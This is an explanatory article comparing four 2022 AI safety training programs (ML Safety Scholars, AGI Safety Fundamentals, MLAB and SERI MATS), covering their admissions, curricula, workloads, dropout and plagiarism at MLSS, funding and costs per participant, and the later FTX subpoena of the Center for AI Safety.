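# ML Safety Scholars and the other AI safety training programs of 2022

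## AI safety training in 2022 and the four programs compared

ML Safety Scholars (MLSS) was a paid online summer course in machine learning and AI safety for undergraduates. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, ran it in 2022 but not in 2023. Three other programs for newcomers also ran in 2022. AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), which began in Cambridge, England, was a part-time reading and discussion course. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) brought programmers to Berkeley, California, for three weeks of intensive coding. SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, paired aspiring researchers with experienced ones.

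AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, though writers at the time often used the two terms interchangeably. In machine learning (ML), the technique behind nearly all modern AI, a program adjusts itself to large amounts of data until it performs a task well, without an engineer writing out the rules.

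Most of the people who organized and funded these programs came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many members consider advanced AI one of the gravest dangers to humanity. EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, started AGISF. Habryka and Buck (2021) wrote in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* that they wanted "technically talented effective altruists" for the first bootcamp. The FTX Future Fund, which paid for MLSS, and Open Philanthropy, which supported SERI MATS, both had roots in the movement.

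### A field short of people

AI safety was a small field in 2022, with about 300 full-time researchers in technical work and 100 in policy and other non-technical work, according to Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). He listed the organizations in the field and estimated the number of full-time researchers at each. The totals are rough. His lower and upper bounds add up to 140 and 761 people, and commenters who knew some of the organizations argued that several of his figures were too high. He also counted participants in programs such as SERI MATS as researchers, so the totals already include some of the trainees. The earlier estimates he collected for technical research were lower than his, ranging from about 50 people in 2020 to between 100 and 200 in 2022. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the whole field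 at about 1,100 people.

McAleese and many others in effective altruism reasoned that the more neglected a problem is, the more one additional person can contribute. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compared roughly 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working to make AI more capable. McAleese thought the second number was far too high because he would count only people who advance the state of the art, but he agreed that safety researchers were the smaller group.

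More beginners do not necessarily help a small field, because they need people to teach them and later to employ them. The organizers of SERI MATS at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) believed that mentors' time was the scarce resource, and said they would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. On that view, the field lacked people who could already do research or were close to it, and a course that produced enthusiastic beginners would relieve that shortage only slowly.

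People in the field call the steps from first interest in AI safety to paid work in it a talent pipeline. A student might meet the arguments in a book or video, study them properly, learn to build ML systems, try a supervised research project and then look for a job. Helping people through these steps, as distinct from doing the research itself, is called field-building. AGISF taught the arguments, MLSS and MLAB mostly taught technical skills, and SERI MATS offered supervised research. MLSS also taught the arguments.

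### How people learned the subject before 2021

Before AGISF, newcomers were largely self-taught, and the reading was scattered. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected the field's writings from 23 books, 420 summaries from a single newsletter, 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews, and 582 wiki entries, along with research papers and forum posts. The volume of work had also grown quickly over the preceding decade.

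AGISF's organizer at EA Cambridge thought people got lost between popular introductions to the dangers of AI and current research, because there was no orderly way from one to the other. Interested people could spend months or years reading scattered blog posts, trying to find out who was working on what and why it mattered. The organizer compared this to a physicist urging everyone to take up quantum physics in a world where no university teaches it.

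Local discussion groups did not fill the gap. In late 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. It was unclear whether attendees needed to know machine learning, so both beginners and experts came. Keen beginners drifted away because they lacked the background and had nobody to teach them, while people who already knew the subject learned little. This is one organizer's impression of one city, given to justify a new course, but others had seen the same need several years earlier.

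Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE) was an earlier project to build an online course. According to *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, the project was motivated by the view that a field of about 100 researchers was "mostly talent-constrained". RAISE stopped operating in June 2019. Leong (2019), in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, attributed the closure to a trial of the material that had found no significant improvement. Habryka, who later helped organize MLAB, replied that he had doubted the team, which seemed to him to have neither experience of alignment research nor the technical background it was trying to teach.

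In a November 2021 note added to the *RAISE post-mortem*, RAISE's founder compared the project with AGISF and was surprised to find that money, time and senior staff explained little of the difference. The founder attributed it instead to AGISF's organizers using existing readings and putting their effort into delivery, whereas RAISE had tried to write everything itself. MLSS later used existing material too, relying on free online university lectures for everything except the safety part.

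Universities offered little AI safety training. TW123, Dan H and colleagues wrote in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (May 2022) that they did not think any university devoted multiple weeks of teaching to AI safety. They cited no survey, and they were advertising a course at the time.

### The four programs

AGISF began with a conversation in November 2020 between its organizer and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who offered to put together a curriculum. From January to March 2021 they tested it on ten leaders of local AI safety groups, who could then lead groups of their own. The organizer expected about 50 applications for the next round and received more than 250. That round ran online in July and August 2021, with 168 participants and 28 discussion leaders. Participants met in groups of about five for an hour and a half each week for seven weeks, and could then spend another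 four weeks on a project of their own. About 120 of the 168 attended at least three quarters of the discussions.

A larger round followed from January to March 2022. That August, the team that had run the earlier rounds founded BlueDot Impact as a separate organization for the courses. *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, BlueDot's later account of the round, reports 450 applications and 342 offers. If everyone had accepted, that one course would have held nearly as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field. The number who took part is harder to establish because the organizers kept no reliable record of attendance in 2022. BlueDot calls the 2022 round the second, presumably leaving out the ten-person pilot, while EA Cambridge had announced it as the third.

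Redwood Research, an alignment research organization in Berkeley, organized MLAB with Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum. Habryka and Buck had planned for about 20 people from January 3 to January 22, 2022, with an optional fourth week for projects, but 28 took part. Participants worked at Constellation, an office that several organizations concerned with humanity's long-term future shared, and spent their days coding in pairs. Buck and Nadeau (2022), in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, invited applications for a second round, planned for August 15 to September 2. They expected to have room for about 40 people and warned that the start might move by a week.

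CAIS put MLSS together in a hurry. It announced the program on May 4, 2022, less than seven weeks before the course began on June 20. When a reader suggested giving more notice next time, the organizers replied that they had seen the need for the program only a few weeks before. The course was entirely online and ran for ten weeks instead of the planned nine. Students who finished received up to $4,500. Thomas Woodside, who managed the program, reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that more than 450 people applied and CAIS admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out.

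SERI MATS started as a trial in late 2021 with a single mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who had also led one of the two groups in AGISF's pilot. SERI found the first candidates by asking AGISF's discussion leaders for recommendations. It paid the candidates to read and write for ten hours a week over six weeks, after which Hubinger would decide who went on to two months of research. The organizers said they wanted to help people move from a reading group like AGISF to part-time or full-time work on alignment problems.

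The summer 2022 round was much bigger. *Summer 2022*, a page on the MATS website, lists 31 fellows (then called scholars) and 7 mentors, with five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. The original plan was slightly longer, with four weeks of reading from June 6, a two-week "research sprint" for scholars and mentors to see whether they suited each other, and then Berkeley from July 25 to September 16. The round was the program's second iteration, as SERI advertised it, and its first full-scale one, as MATS now describes it.

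The programs required very different amounts of work from each participant, so headcounts alone are a poor measure of how much training each provided. AGISF's participants in summer 2021 reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, or about 34 hours over seven weeks. MLAB participants did eight hours of pair programming a day, five or six days a week, for a total of 120 to 144 hours in three weeks, not counting lectures and reading. CAIS told MLSS applicants to expect 30 to 40 hours a week, or 270 to 360 over the planned nine weeks, roughly eight to ten times the AGISF total. Woodside found that many applicants thought this was an exaggeration, but 47 percent of graduates reported spending more than 30 hours a week.

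The organizers treated their programs as complementary. SERI wanted applicants who understood the field about as well as someone who had completed AGISF. Woodside looked for MLSS teaching assistants on AGISF's message board. Buck and Nadeau pointed out that their August bootcamp overlapped with MLSS by only one week, which students could skip, so a determined undergraduate could do both in one summer.

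### Other programs of the year

Newcomers had other choices in 2022, including three programs that differed widely in format. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) offered a paid ten-week research fellowship in Cambridge, England, on threats to humanity's survival in general, and expected about 10 of its fellows to work on AI. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruited 20 fellows from fields such as neuroscience, philosophy and evolutionary biology for 12 weeks with 14 mentors from alignment research. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* (adamShimi, 2021) invited applications to AI Safety Camp, which ran online from January to May. Participants worked in teams on open problems proposed by mentors, for about an hour each working day and seven hours on a weekend sprint day.

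## Who was admitted and what they were taught

### Admission

CAIS intended MLSS for undergraduates who had not yet studied machine learning. TW123 and colleagues asked applicants to know differential calculus and either linear algebra or introductory statistics, and to program well enough to pick up Python quickly, since the course would not teach it. School leavers about to start university could also apply, as could graduate students, but undergraduates had priority over graduate students. CAIS admitted a little under a quarter of applicants.

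Many of the students who finished were not beginners. Woodside reports that 48 percent of the 63 graduates had already taken an online ML course, 34 percent had taken one at their university, and 26 percent had used ML in a job. Two thirds had read a book on AI safety, and 29 percent had completed AGISF or a similar reading group. These figures exclude the students who dropped out, who may have known less.

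Woodside found no significant relationship between graduates' grades and whether they had taken an online ML course, advanced mathematics or AGISF. But students could resubmit failed assignments, and nearly always passed the second time, which probably hid some of the advantage of coming prepared. He thought some students clearly lacked the programming background they needed, and recommended asking future applicants for evidence that they could write a fairly large amount of code.

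AGISF was much easier to get into, and its organizers offered places to 76 percent of applicants in 2022. The curriculum that Ngo compiled required no knowledge of machine learning, only some fluency in basic statistics and mathematical notation. The number of discussion leaders limited the course more than the number of good applicants did, and BlueDot Impact recalls messaging acquaintances at the last minute to find enough leaders. In 2021 the organizers had ranked applicants by their knowledge of AI safety, ML skills and career stage, so that people of similar background could share a group. They later concluded they had probably rejected some good candidates, because the application form asked vague questions and some people answered in a single sentence.

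Redwood Research expected more technical skill from MLAB applicants. Buck and Nadeau wanted strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics. Applicants filled in a form, took online tests and then talked to one of the organizers. They did not have to be sure they wanted a career in applied ML, but the selection strongly favored people who hoped to work on alignment or another part of effective altruism. About two thirds of the January participants were students, and the organizers expected about half to be students in August. The organizers published no acceptance rate but said the first round had many more applicants than places.

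SERI wanted people with AGISF-level knowledge of alignment who had already done technical research in a field such as computer science, physics or neuroscience. Each mentor wrote selection questions, and applicants answered those of every mentor they hoped to work with. For the next round, which *SERI MATS Program* announced that autumn, SERI preferred postgraduate-level research experience and warned that the questions "can be quite hard". The program accepted 33 percent of its applicants in summer 2022. SERI asked for far more than MLSS did but admitted a larger share of applicants, probably because its requirements and questions discouraged weaker candidates from applying.

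Scholars admitted to SERI MATS would go to Berkeley to do research only if the reading and a two-week sprint, which served as a trial with a mentor, went well. One reader of the announcement objected that this would deter cautious applicants, because an undergraduate who failed the trial in mid-July would have given up other plans for the summer. The reader suggested letting scholars try two or three mentors for a shorter time each, or promising other paid work to anyone left without a mentor.

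The same reader accepted that SERI's design would be fine if more than 90 percent of scholars continued to the research stage, few of them suited more than one project, and a two-week trial was much more valuable than a one-week trial. The reader doubted the last two conditions. SERI's announcement did not give the percentage of scholars expected to continue, so applicants could not judge the risk they were taking. For the winter round, SERI again planned to take only "select scholars" from the online training to Berkeley.

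### The curricula

MLSS began with two weeks of general machine learning from an MIT course. Students learned how a program can sort examples into classes by drawing a boundary between them, and how gradient descent improves such a program by repeatedly making small changes to its numbers that reduce its errors. Those who already knew this could study material from a doctoral course at Carnegie Mellon University instead.

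Students then spent three weeks on deep learning, mostly through University of Michigan lectures. Deep learning uses neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations. The lectures began with image recognition and went on to language processing and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. CAIS fit about three weeks of university lectures into each week of the program.

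Weeks six to eight covered ML safety, with lectures by Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS. After an introduction to the ways engineers analyze accidents, Hendrycks divided the subject into four areas:

- Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are highly unusual or when someone has designed them to fool it.
- Monitoring means detecting problems in a system, such as an ability nobody expected or a trojan, a hidden behavior that someone has planted in it.
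- Alignment covered honest models, ways to make systems averse to seeking power, and machine ethics.
- Systemic safety uses ML to make the surrounding world safer, for example through better decision-making or stronger defenses against cyberattacks.

The course closed with an optional final project, for which CAIS had planned one week but which took two.

Students also discussed the wider arguments about AI every week. They started with a documentary, *We Need To Talk About A.I.*, and had to pick one of its claims and investigate whether it was true. By week five they were reading Joseph Carlsmith's long report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* From week three they summarized research papers, and later had to name a strength or weakness that the paper did not mention. *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, the course's study guide, lists all these tasks.

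MLAB participants learned by rebuilding well-known systems. In the first week of the January round, they built ResNet, a neural network that recognizes images, and loaded it with the numbers from a trained copy. They also wrote a simplified version of PyTorch, the software library they were using to build networks, including the part that works out how each number in a network contributes to its errors. In the second week, they built two language models: BERT, which Google designed to analyze text, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI system that generates text. They then trained both further on specific tasks or texts.

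The third week covered how to train one large model across many chips, and reinforcement learning, including its use on language models. All three weeks included interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Buck and Nadeau warned that not everyone would finish every part, and said they would rather have participants understand the material deeply. Some participants were surprised that the main curriculum included so little about alignment, which they encountered mostly in question sessions with researchers and in casual conversation. Redwood Research ran the second round in August 2022 and later offered the curriculum to anyone who asked for it.

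AGISF participants read articles and parts of papers before each discussion and had no programming assignments. Ngo's curriculum from late 2022, which includes some readings newer than that year's January round, starts with an optional week on machine learning. The next three weeks cover why people expect AGI and how it could go wrong. Topics include reward misspecification, in which developers reward a system for something other than what they want, and goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with the right reward still learns the wrong goal.

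The second half covered proposed solutions, beginning with training on human feedback. Participants then studied ways to help people supervise tasks too hard for them to judge directly. One was debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human picks the winner, and the groups tried it in a simple game. The next week covered interpretability, and the last week combined mathematical theories of intelligent agents, AI governance and career advice. Participants could then spend at least ten hours on a project, such as training a small network or criticizing one of the readings.

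BlueDot later described the 2022 curriculum as "a static list of resources" with a few open-ended discussion prompts. In 2021, the 83 participants who returned the feedback form had given the exercises an average of 5.7 out of 10, against 7.8 for the discussions. Many had skipped the exercises because their discussion leaders never brought them up.

SERI MATS had the least uniform curriculum, since most of the work depended on the mentor. Scholars read about one research agenda and discussed it with others before the trial. In Berkeley, MATS ran seminars alongside the research. In the winter round, mentors were to meet scholars for one or two hours a week and choose their initial research direction. Scholars were to develop their own directions as the program went on.

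The programs differed greatly in how deeply they taught the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all modern language models. A transformer processes text by letting each word draw information from the other words most relevant to it, a mechanism called attention. MLSS introduced transformers in week five. Students watched lectures, worked through a tutorial on using ready-made transformers, and summarized the 2017 paper that introduced the design and the 2018 paper on BERT. The only required assignments that week were the summaries and a set of lecture notes, because CAIS had made the programming assignment optional.

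MLAB participants spent a week on transformers, or 40 to 48 hours of pair programming. They had to write every part of BERT themselves, and could check their code directly by loading BERT's trained weights into it. A participant who misunderstood attention would find out when the program produced nonsense, whereas an MLSS student could write a decent summary without noticing the mistake.

AGISF's most detailed reading on how transformers work was optional, and Ngo expected it to take 90 minutes. Participants did read a short article about finding and editing facts inside a GPT model. Ngo wrote that the course did not aim to teach practical ML skills and referred people who wanted them elsewhere. A SERI MATS scholar might spend months studying transformers or hardly study them, depending on the project.

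### Planned hours

The planned workload ranged from about 25 hours for AGISF to about 440 for SERI MATS. The AGISF figure is based on the 2021 format, which had seven weekly discussions of an hour and a half, each with about two hours of reading, for a total of 24.5 hours without the project. The SERI MATS announcement gave ten hours a week for the four weeks of reading but no weekly figure for the rest. The total of 440 assumes 40 hours a week for both the two-week trial and the eight weeks of research. SERI stated 40 hours a week for the research stage of the winter round. The figure for the trial is an assumption, and at 20 hours a week the total would be 400.

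| Program | Entry requirements | Selection | Format | Planned hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLSS | Calculus, some programming, and linear algebra or statistics; undergraduates first | Just over 100 admitted from more than 450 applicants | Nine weeks online, with lectures and assignments | 270 to 360 |
| AGISF | Basic statistics and mathematical notation | 342 offers to 450 applicants | Seven weeks of reading and small-group discussion | About 25, plus an optional project |
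| MLAB | Strong programming and a year of university mathematics | Online tests and a conversation; rate unpublished | Three weeks in person, coding in pairs | At least 120 of pair programming |
| SERI MATS | Research experience and AGISF-level knowledge | Mentors' own questions; 33 percent accepted | Six weeks online, then eight in Berkeley | About 440 |

Students did not always keep to these planned hours. In MLSS, 22 percent of graduates reported spending 20 hours a week or less. AGISF participants in 2021 reported spending about 34 hours, more than the 25 the format implied. SERI MATS scholars spent most of their hours on a single research project, while MLSS students covered three university-style courses.

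### Where MLSS's teaching fell short

Forty-one students, about 40 percent of those admitted, dropped out of MLSS. Woodside collected their reasons, and some students gave more than one. Thirteen had personal, family or health problems, 12 wanted to spend their time on other things, and 8 found the course harder or more time-consuming than they had expected. Eight had plagiarized. Four never submitted the first assignment or answered messages.

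Woodside thought a blunter warning about the workload would have prevented much of this. Applicants had only needed to tick a box to confirm that they had the time. He proposed telling future applicants that earlier students had thought the stated hours were exaggerated. Some of those who left suggested a slower track for people with other commitments.

Women were more likely to leave than men. Woodside estimated an odds ratio of 5.5, meaning that the ratio of leavers to stayers was about 5.5 times as high among women as among men. The 80 percent confidence interval was 2.6 to 12. The more commonly reported 95 percent interval would be about 1.7 to 18, using the usual approximation. The difference therefore seems real, but its size is very uncertain. Woodside also tested several other factors, which raises the chance that one would look important by luck, and staff guessed the gender of students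 who had not reported it.

Women cited personal, family or health reasons for leaving more often than men did (20 percent compared with 9 percent). CAIS also detected plagiarism more often among women who dropped out. Woodside did not claim to have fully explained the gap. He regretted not offering extensions more actively and not following up more with students who were falling behind, especially women.

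CAIS suspected 19 students of plagiarism, nearly a fifth of those it had admitted. Woodside kept the detection method secret to protect it, so outsiders cannot check the count. At least two students seemed to have enrolled intending to copy every assignment, and CAIS expelled them. Woodside believed the stipend had increased cheating, but he also blamed the rules. CAIS had no detailed plagiarism policy at the start, and one student did not seem to know what counted as plagiarism in programming. Extensions were officially available only for reasons such as illness, so students who were struggling as a deadline approached could ask for an exception, drop out or cheat. Students who found the assignments hardest plagiarized most. For a future course, Woodside recommended a clear policy from the first day and some late days that students could use without giving a reason.

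The deadlines also contributed to deep learning taking up time meant for safety. Work for week five was due on the first day of week seven, and many students did not start a week's lectures until the following week. The deep learning material was hard, and they fell further behind. CAIS extended deadlines for everyone several times and canceled one assignment. Woodside estimated that students spent about two weeks on ML safety instead of three. He recommended dropping the opening weeks of general machine learning, which students had found less useful, giving more time to deep learning and safety, and setting smaller deadlines more often.

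CAIS also loosened the graduation rules. Students originally had to pass every assignment, but CAIS later let them miss two. Without this change, about six of the 63 would probably not have graduated in time. One graduate advised "changing more between runs and less within them".

The graduates still rated most of the teaching well. All 63 answered an anonymous survey, which was required for their final payment, and 62 percent called the deep learning part "very useful". They also liked the office hours, the programming assignments and especially the research papers. One wrote that summarizing the papers "felt like I was roleplaying as a researcher". The survey did not include dropouts, but Woodside asked them for feedback separately and found it fairly similar, with more requests for a lighter workload.

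The weekly discussions went badly. CAIS had too few teaching assistants to put one in each group, so the assistants moved between online rooms, and some students ended up in rooms with people who had turned off their cameras and microphones. AGISF, where discussion was the main activity, gave every group its own leader. Woodside concluded that he would hold discussions again only if someone was assigned to lead them.

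Having a leader for each group did not guarantee attendance either. About 71 percent of AGISF's participants in summer 2021 came to at least three quarters of the discussions, but a few groups dwindled to nothing while others thrived. MLSS's graduation rate of about 60 percent is not directly comparable, because MLSS graduates had to pass nearly all the assignments, while AGISF participants only had to attend for an hour and a half a week. AGISF has no comparable figure for 2022 because discussion leaders mostly ignored the attendance form. BlueDot admits that it also "had no idea if people were doing the readings".

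## What each program was for and who paid

### Obstacles and assumptions

Each group of organizers had its own explanation of what kept newcomers out of AI safety and designed its program to address it. When SERI advertised the summer 2022 round, it published a "theory of change", the term charities use for an account of how an organization's activity leads to the result it wants. The other organizers explained their reasoning less formally, in announcements and later reports.

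AGISF's organizer saw the lack of an orderly route from popular introductions to current research as a problem, so the course offered selected readings and a group to discuss them with. BlueDot Impact lists three objectives for the 2022 round: to teach participants about alignment, to motivate them to work on it, and to help them find opportunities. The second objective made AGISF a recruiting effort as well as a course. In *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the advertisement for the early 2023 round, the organizers offered participants support to "engage, evaluate and debate these arguments". The second objective fits a little awkwardly with that offer, because a participant could evaluate the arguments, as advertised, and reject them.

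AGISF was based on the assumption that many people were already interested in AI safety and mainly lacked structure. The large number of applications shows that people wanted such a course, but not that disorganized reading had kept them from doing research.

CAIS was trying to address a different shortage. TW123 and colleagues argued that much safety research studied existing machine learning systems, so contributors needed to understand the fundamentals. Many students learned these at university, but some had badly timed courses or a free summer. The lectures were already public, or soon would be, so the purpose of MLSS, they wrote, was "not to provide proprietary lessons but to better facilitate learning".

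Woodside acknowledged that anyone could study the whole course alone and ask the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund with roots in effective altruism, for money to live on meanwhile. MLSS added deadlines, fellow students, teaching assistants who held a combined 16 office hours a week, and a credential that would look better on a résumé than "self-studying". Woodside also thought that many students found grant applications intimidating, and that funders might hesitate to pay an unsupervised student with no track record, whereas CAIS could check students' assignments before paying them.

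Buck and Nadeau's rationale for Redwood Research's bootcamp, MLAB, was that alignment research on ML systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems for any other reason. They therefore argued that participants might as well study the systems directly and apply the knowledge to alignment later. Buck believed that people learn these skills faster by building small things than by reading papers or trying to reproduce whole ones, because they discover their mistakes sooner. He also expected MLAB to help people who planned to do theoretical work.

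The bootcamp would also prepare people for jobs making AI more capable if those jobs require the same skills. Buck thought the best curriculum for ML work at places other than Redwood would be "not that different". Redwood relied mainly on how it chose applicants to avoid training people for the wrong jobs. It also had a more immediate interest in the bootcamp, since it hired several people from the first round.

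In its theory of change, SERI called alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on its basic questions and methods. It wanted to support many research agendas, so that they would be less likely to all fail for the same reason. It also thought that working one-to-one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn alignment theory, and that reading alone worked less well for many people.

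That made mentors' time the scarce resource, so SERI let mentors shape the program to suit themselves and leave whenever they wanted. For the first few months, it preferred scholars to work on their mentor's agenda, partly because they might give back some of the mentor's time by acting as research assistants. It hoped they would later pursue their own agendas and mentor others, which would ease the shortage.

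SERI also believed that many potential alignment researchers had the talent but lacked contacts, colleagues, financial security or a willingness to take risks. Its housing, offices and stipends addressed the first three obstacles. Its admissions process was harder to reconcile with helping people who were reluctant to take risks, because scholars had to pass a trial partway through the summer. A program in which newcomers begin with their mentor's ideas can also only be as varied as its mentors, and the announcement named six.

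### Whether the programs formed a sequence

The four programs look like successive steps, from AGISF through MLSS and MLAB to research at SERI MATS. The organizers sometimes encouraged this view. For example, SERI asked for AGISF-level knowledge, and Redwood pointed out that students could do both MLSS and MLAB.

However, only 29 percent of MLSS graduates, about 18 of the 63, had completed AGISF or a similar reading group. MLSS itself taught the arguments for AI safety, so students did not need AGISF first. According to Woodside, 90 percent of graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, which is unsurprising given that CAIS advertised on the movement's forums and through its local groups.

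The 2022 schedules also made it impossible to take all four programs in order. The summer round of SERI MATS overlapped with both MLSS and the August bootcamp, and its applications closed in May, before MLSS began. After AGISF, a student could go to SERI MATS in the summer, or take MLSS and MLAB and then apply for the winter round of SERI MATS.

The gap between the courses and SERI MATS was larger. SERI wanted people who had already done technical research, and the other programs offered little of it beyond short projects, which were optional in MLSS. Half of the MLSS graduates were in their first or second year of university that fall, so many were probably years away from the postgraduate-level experience that SERI preferred for its winter round. The programs worked better as separate ways into the field for people at different stages than as a sequence for one person to follow.

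### The funders

The FTX Future Fund paid for MLSS. The fund was the part of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's foundation that aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It was testing regranting, in which a funder lets chosen individuals recommend grants from its money. According to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), more than 100 regrantors had budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. The fund's staff screened their recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and typically approved them within 72 hours. By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, including up to $490,000 for MLSS to teach up to 100 students.

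This speed may explain how CAIS could put a course together in a few weeks. The fund expanded regranting from 20 people to more than 100 in early April, and CAIS announced MLSS on May 4. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time over 2022 and early 2023 was 29 days, so waiting for a typical response from it would have taken most of that time.

The faster process involved less scrutiny. Beckstead and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring so much to the regrantor. They listed MLSS among the grants they found exciting but did not say whether it was part of that 80 percent.

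SERI MATS had two known funders for its summer round. Open Philanthropy made three grants, worth $1,008,127 in all, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supported SERI's work on the program. The Long-Term Future Fund added $316,000 in June, according to *April 2023*, its report on grants since January 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Open Philanthropy also provided about 45 percent of that fund's money in 2022. If the same share of the fund's SERI MATS grant came from Open Philanthropy, it supplied about 87 percent of the $1.32 million total.

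It is less clear who paid for AGISF's January round. BlueDot Impact gives the round's cost but not who funded it. Open Philanthropy awarded BlueDot $2,009,000 for general support in June 2022, about three months after the round ended, so that money probably went to later courses.

Redwood Research has apparently never published a budget for MLAB. Habryka and Buck promised to cover all participants' expenses for the January bootcamp. For the August one, Redwood offered travel, housing and food, and salaries for the teaching assistants. Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, awarded it $10.7 million for general support in August, but it is unknown how much of this went to MLAB.

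### Cost per person

The figures below divide the known money by the number of people. They do not all measure the same thing.

| Program | Known cost or funding | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGISF, January 2022 | About £150,000, implied by the cost per student | 342 offers | About £440 |
| MLSS, on the full grant | $490,000 | 104 admitted, 63 graduated | $4,700 per student admitted, $7,800 per graduate |
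| MLSS, on CAIS's later budget figure | $330,000 | 104 admitted, 63 graduated | $3,200 per student admitted, $5,200 per graduate |
| MLAB, January 2022 | Unpublished | 28 participants | Unknown |
| SERI MATS, summer 2022 | $1,324,127 | 31 scholars | About $43,000 |

BlueDot does not specify what its £440 (about $590 at the exchange rate of early 2022) included. Two people spent two weeks evaluating applications, and one person then spent three months full-time on logistics. If the £440 left out their pay, the true cost was much higher.

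The fund would pay at most $490,000 for MLSS. A hundred full stipends of $4,500 would have used $450,000 of that, but 41 students dropped out and CAIS did not pay them the final stipend. Full stipends for the 63 graduates would have totaled $283,500.

The lower figure, $330,000, comes from *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a set of models that CAIS published in July 2023. It is a target budget, not a record of what CAIS spent. CAIS modeled the program as though it had not happened yet, but drew on what it had learned from recent programs. The figure is plausible, since it would leave $46,500 for teaching assistants and other costs after full stipends for the graduates. The Future Fund's grant did not cover the whole cost, since a separate Long-Term Future Fund grant supported Woodside for the first half of his work on the program.

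The SERI MATS figure is based on the assumptions that both grants went entirely to the summer round and that nobody else contributed. Full stipends for 31 scholars would have cost $682,000, just over half the money. That leaves about $21,000 per scholar for accommodation, offices, events and running the program, which is plausible for a summer that included eight weeks in Berkeley.

Dividing cost by planned hours changes the comparison. MLSS cost $13 to $17 per planned hour for each admitted student, even counting the full grant and the stipend. AGISF cost about $24 per planned hour, although participants in that format received no stipend and spent most of the time reading. SERI MATS cost about $97. MLSS looks cheap partly because the calculation includes hours that its 41 dropouts never worked. Counting only graduates, MLSS cost $22 to $29 per planned hour.

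### The purpose of the stipends

CAIS paid students $500 a week for nine weeks, and those who skipped the final project received $4,000 in total. At the expected 30 to 40 hours a week, the stipend came to between $12.50 and $17 an hour. Woodside wanted to support students who could not afford a summer without income, but to keep the stipend low enough that people already able to do research would not choose a course instead. He set it near what undergraduates often received for summer research.

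Most graduates said they would not have done MLSS without the stipend. Five said it was their main reason for joining, which Woodside thought was acceptable because the stipend brought in more than 30 motivated students who otherwise could not have taken part. The question was hypothetical, and some students might have managed without the stipend, but the survey was anonymous and they had little reason to exaggerate. Seventy-eight percent thought the amount was about right, but this is weaker evidence, as Woodside noted, because everyone who answered had accepted the offer knowing what it paid.

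Paying students directly was an alternative to running a program like MLSS. Beckstead and colleagues report more than 20 regrants of $3,000 to $20,000 to promising university students for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety. MLSS cost $4,700 per student admitted, about as much as the smaller of these grants, and included teaching and supervision.

SERI paid $6,000 for completing the reading and the two-week trial, and another $16,000 at the end of the program. At 40 hours a week for the trial and the research, each payment comes to about $50 an hour, three to four times the MLSS rate. SERI was recruiting people with research experience, who had better-paid alternatives, and it had named a lack of financial stability among the barriers it wanted to remove.

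The first payment also weakened the objection that cautious applicants would not risk a summer on a trial they might fail. A scholar who completed the trial but did not go on to Berkeley would still have $6,000, more than an MLSS student earned in nine weeks, though they might have missed an internship.

### After FTX's collapse

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about two and a half months after MLSS ended, and funding for the whole field shrank. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of the year and would have rejected 28 percent of its earlier 2022 grants under the new standards.

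FTX, by then bankrupt, asked a Delaware court on October 25, 2023 to let it subpoena CAIS for information about at least $6.5 million in transfers CAIS had received, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Administrators of a bankrupt company often try to recover payments it made shortly before it failed, so that they can repay creditors. crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety* dates the transfers to between May and September 2022 and reports FTX's allegation that CAIS had not responded to requests for a voluntary accounting, though the two sides had been in contact by phone and email. Both articles appeared before the court had ruled.

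The MLSS grant falls in the right period and may have been part of the $6.5 million, but it would have been less than 8 percent of that total. CAIS also had support from Open Philanthropy, whose *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022, the month of the bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy gave CAIS another $4,025,729 for general support in 2023, then an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 that October.

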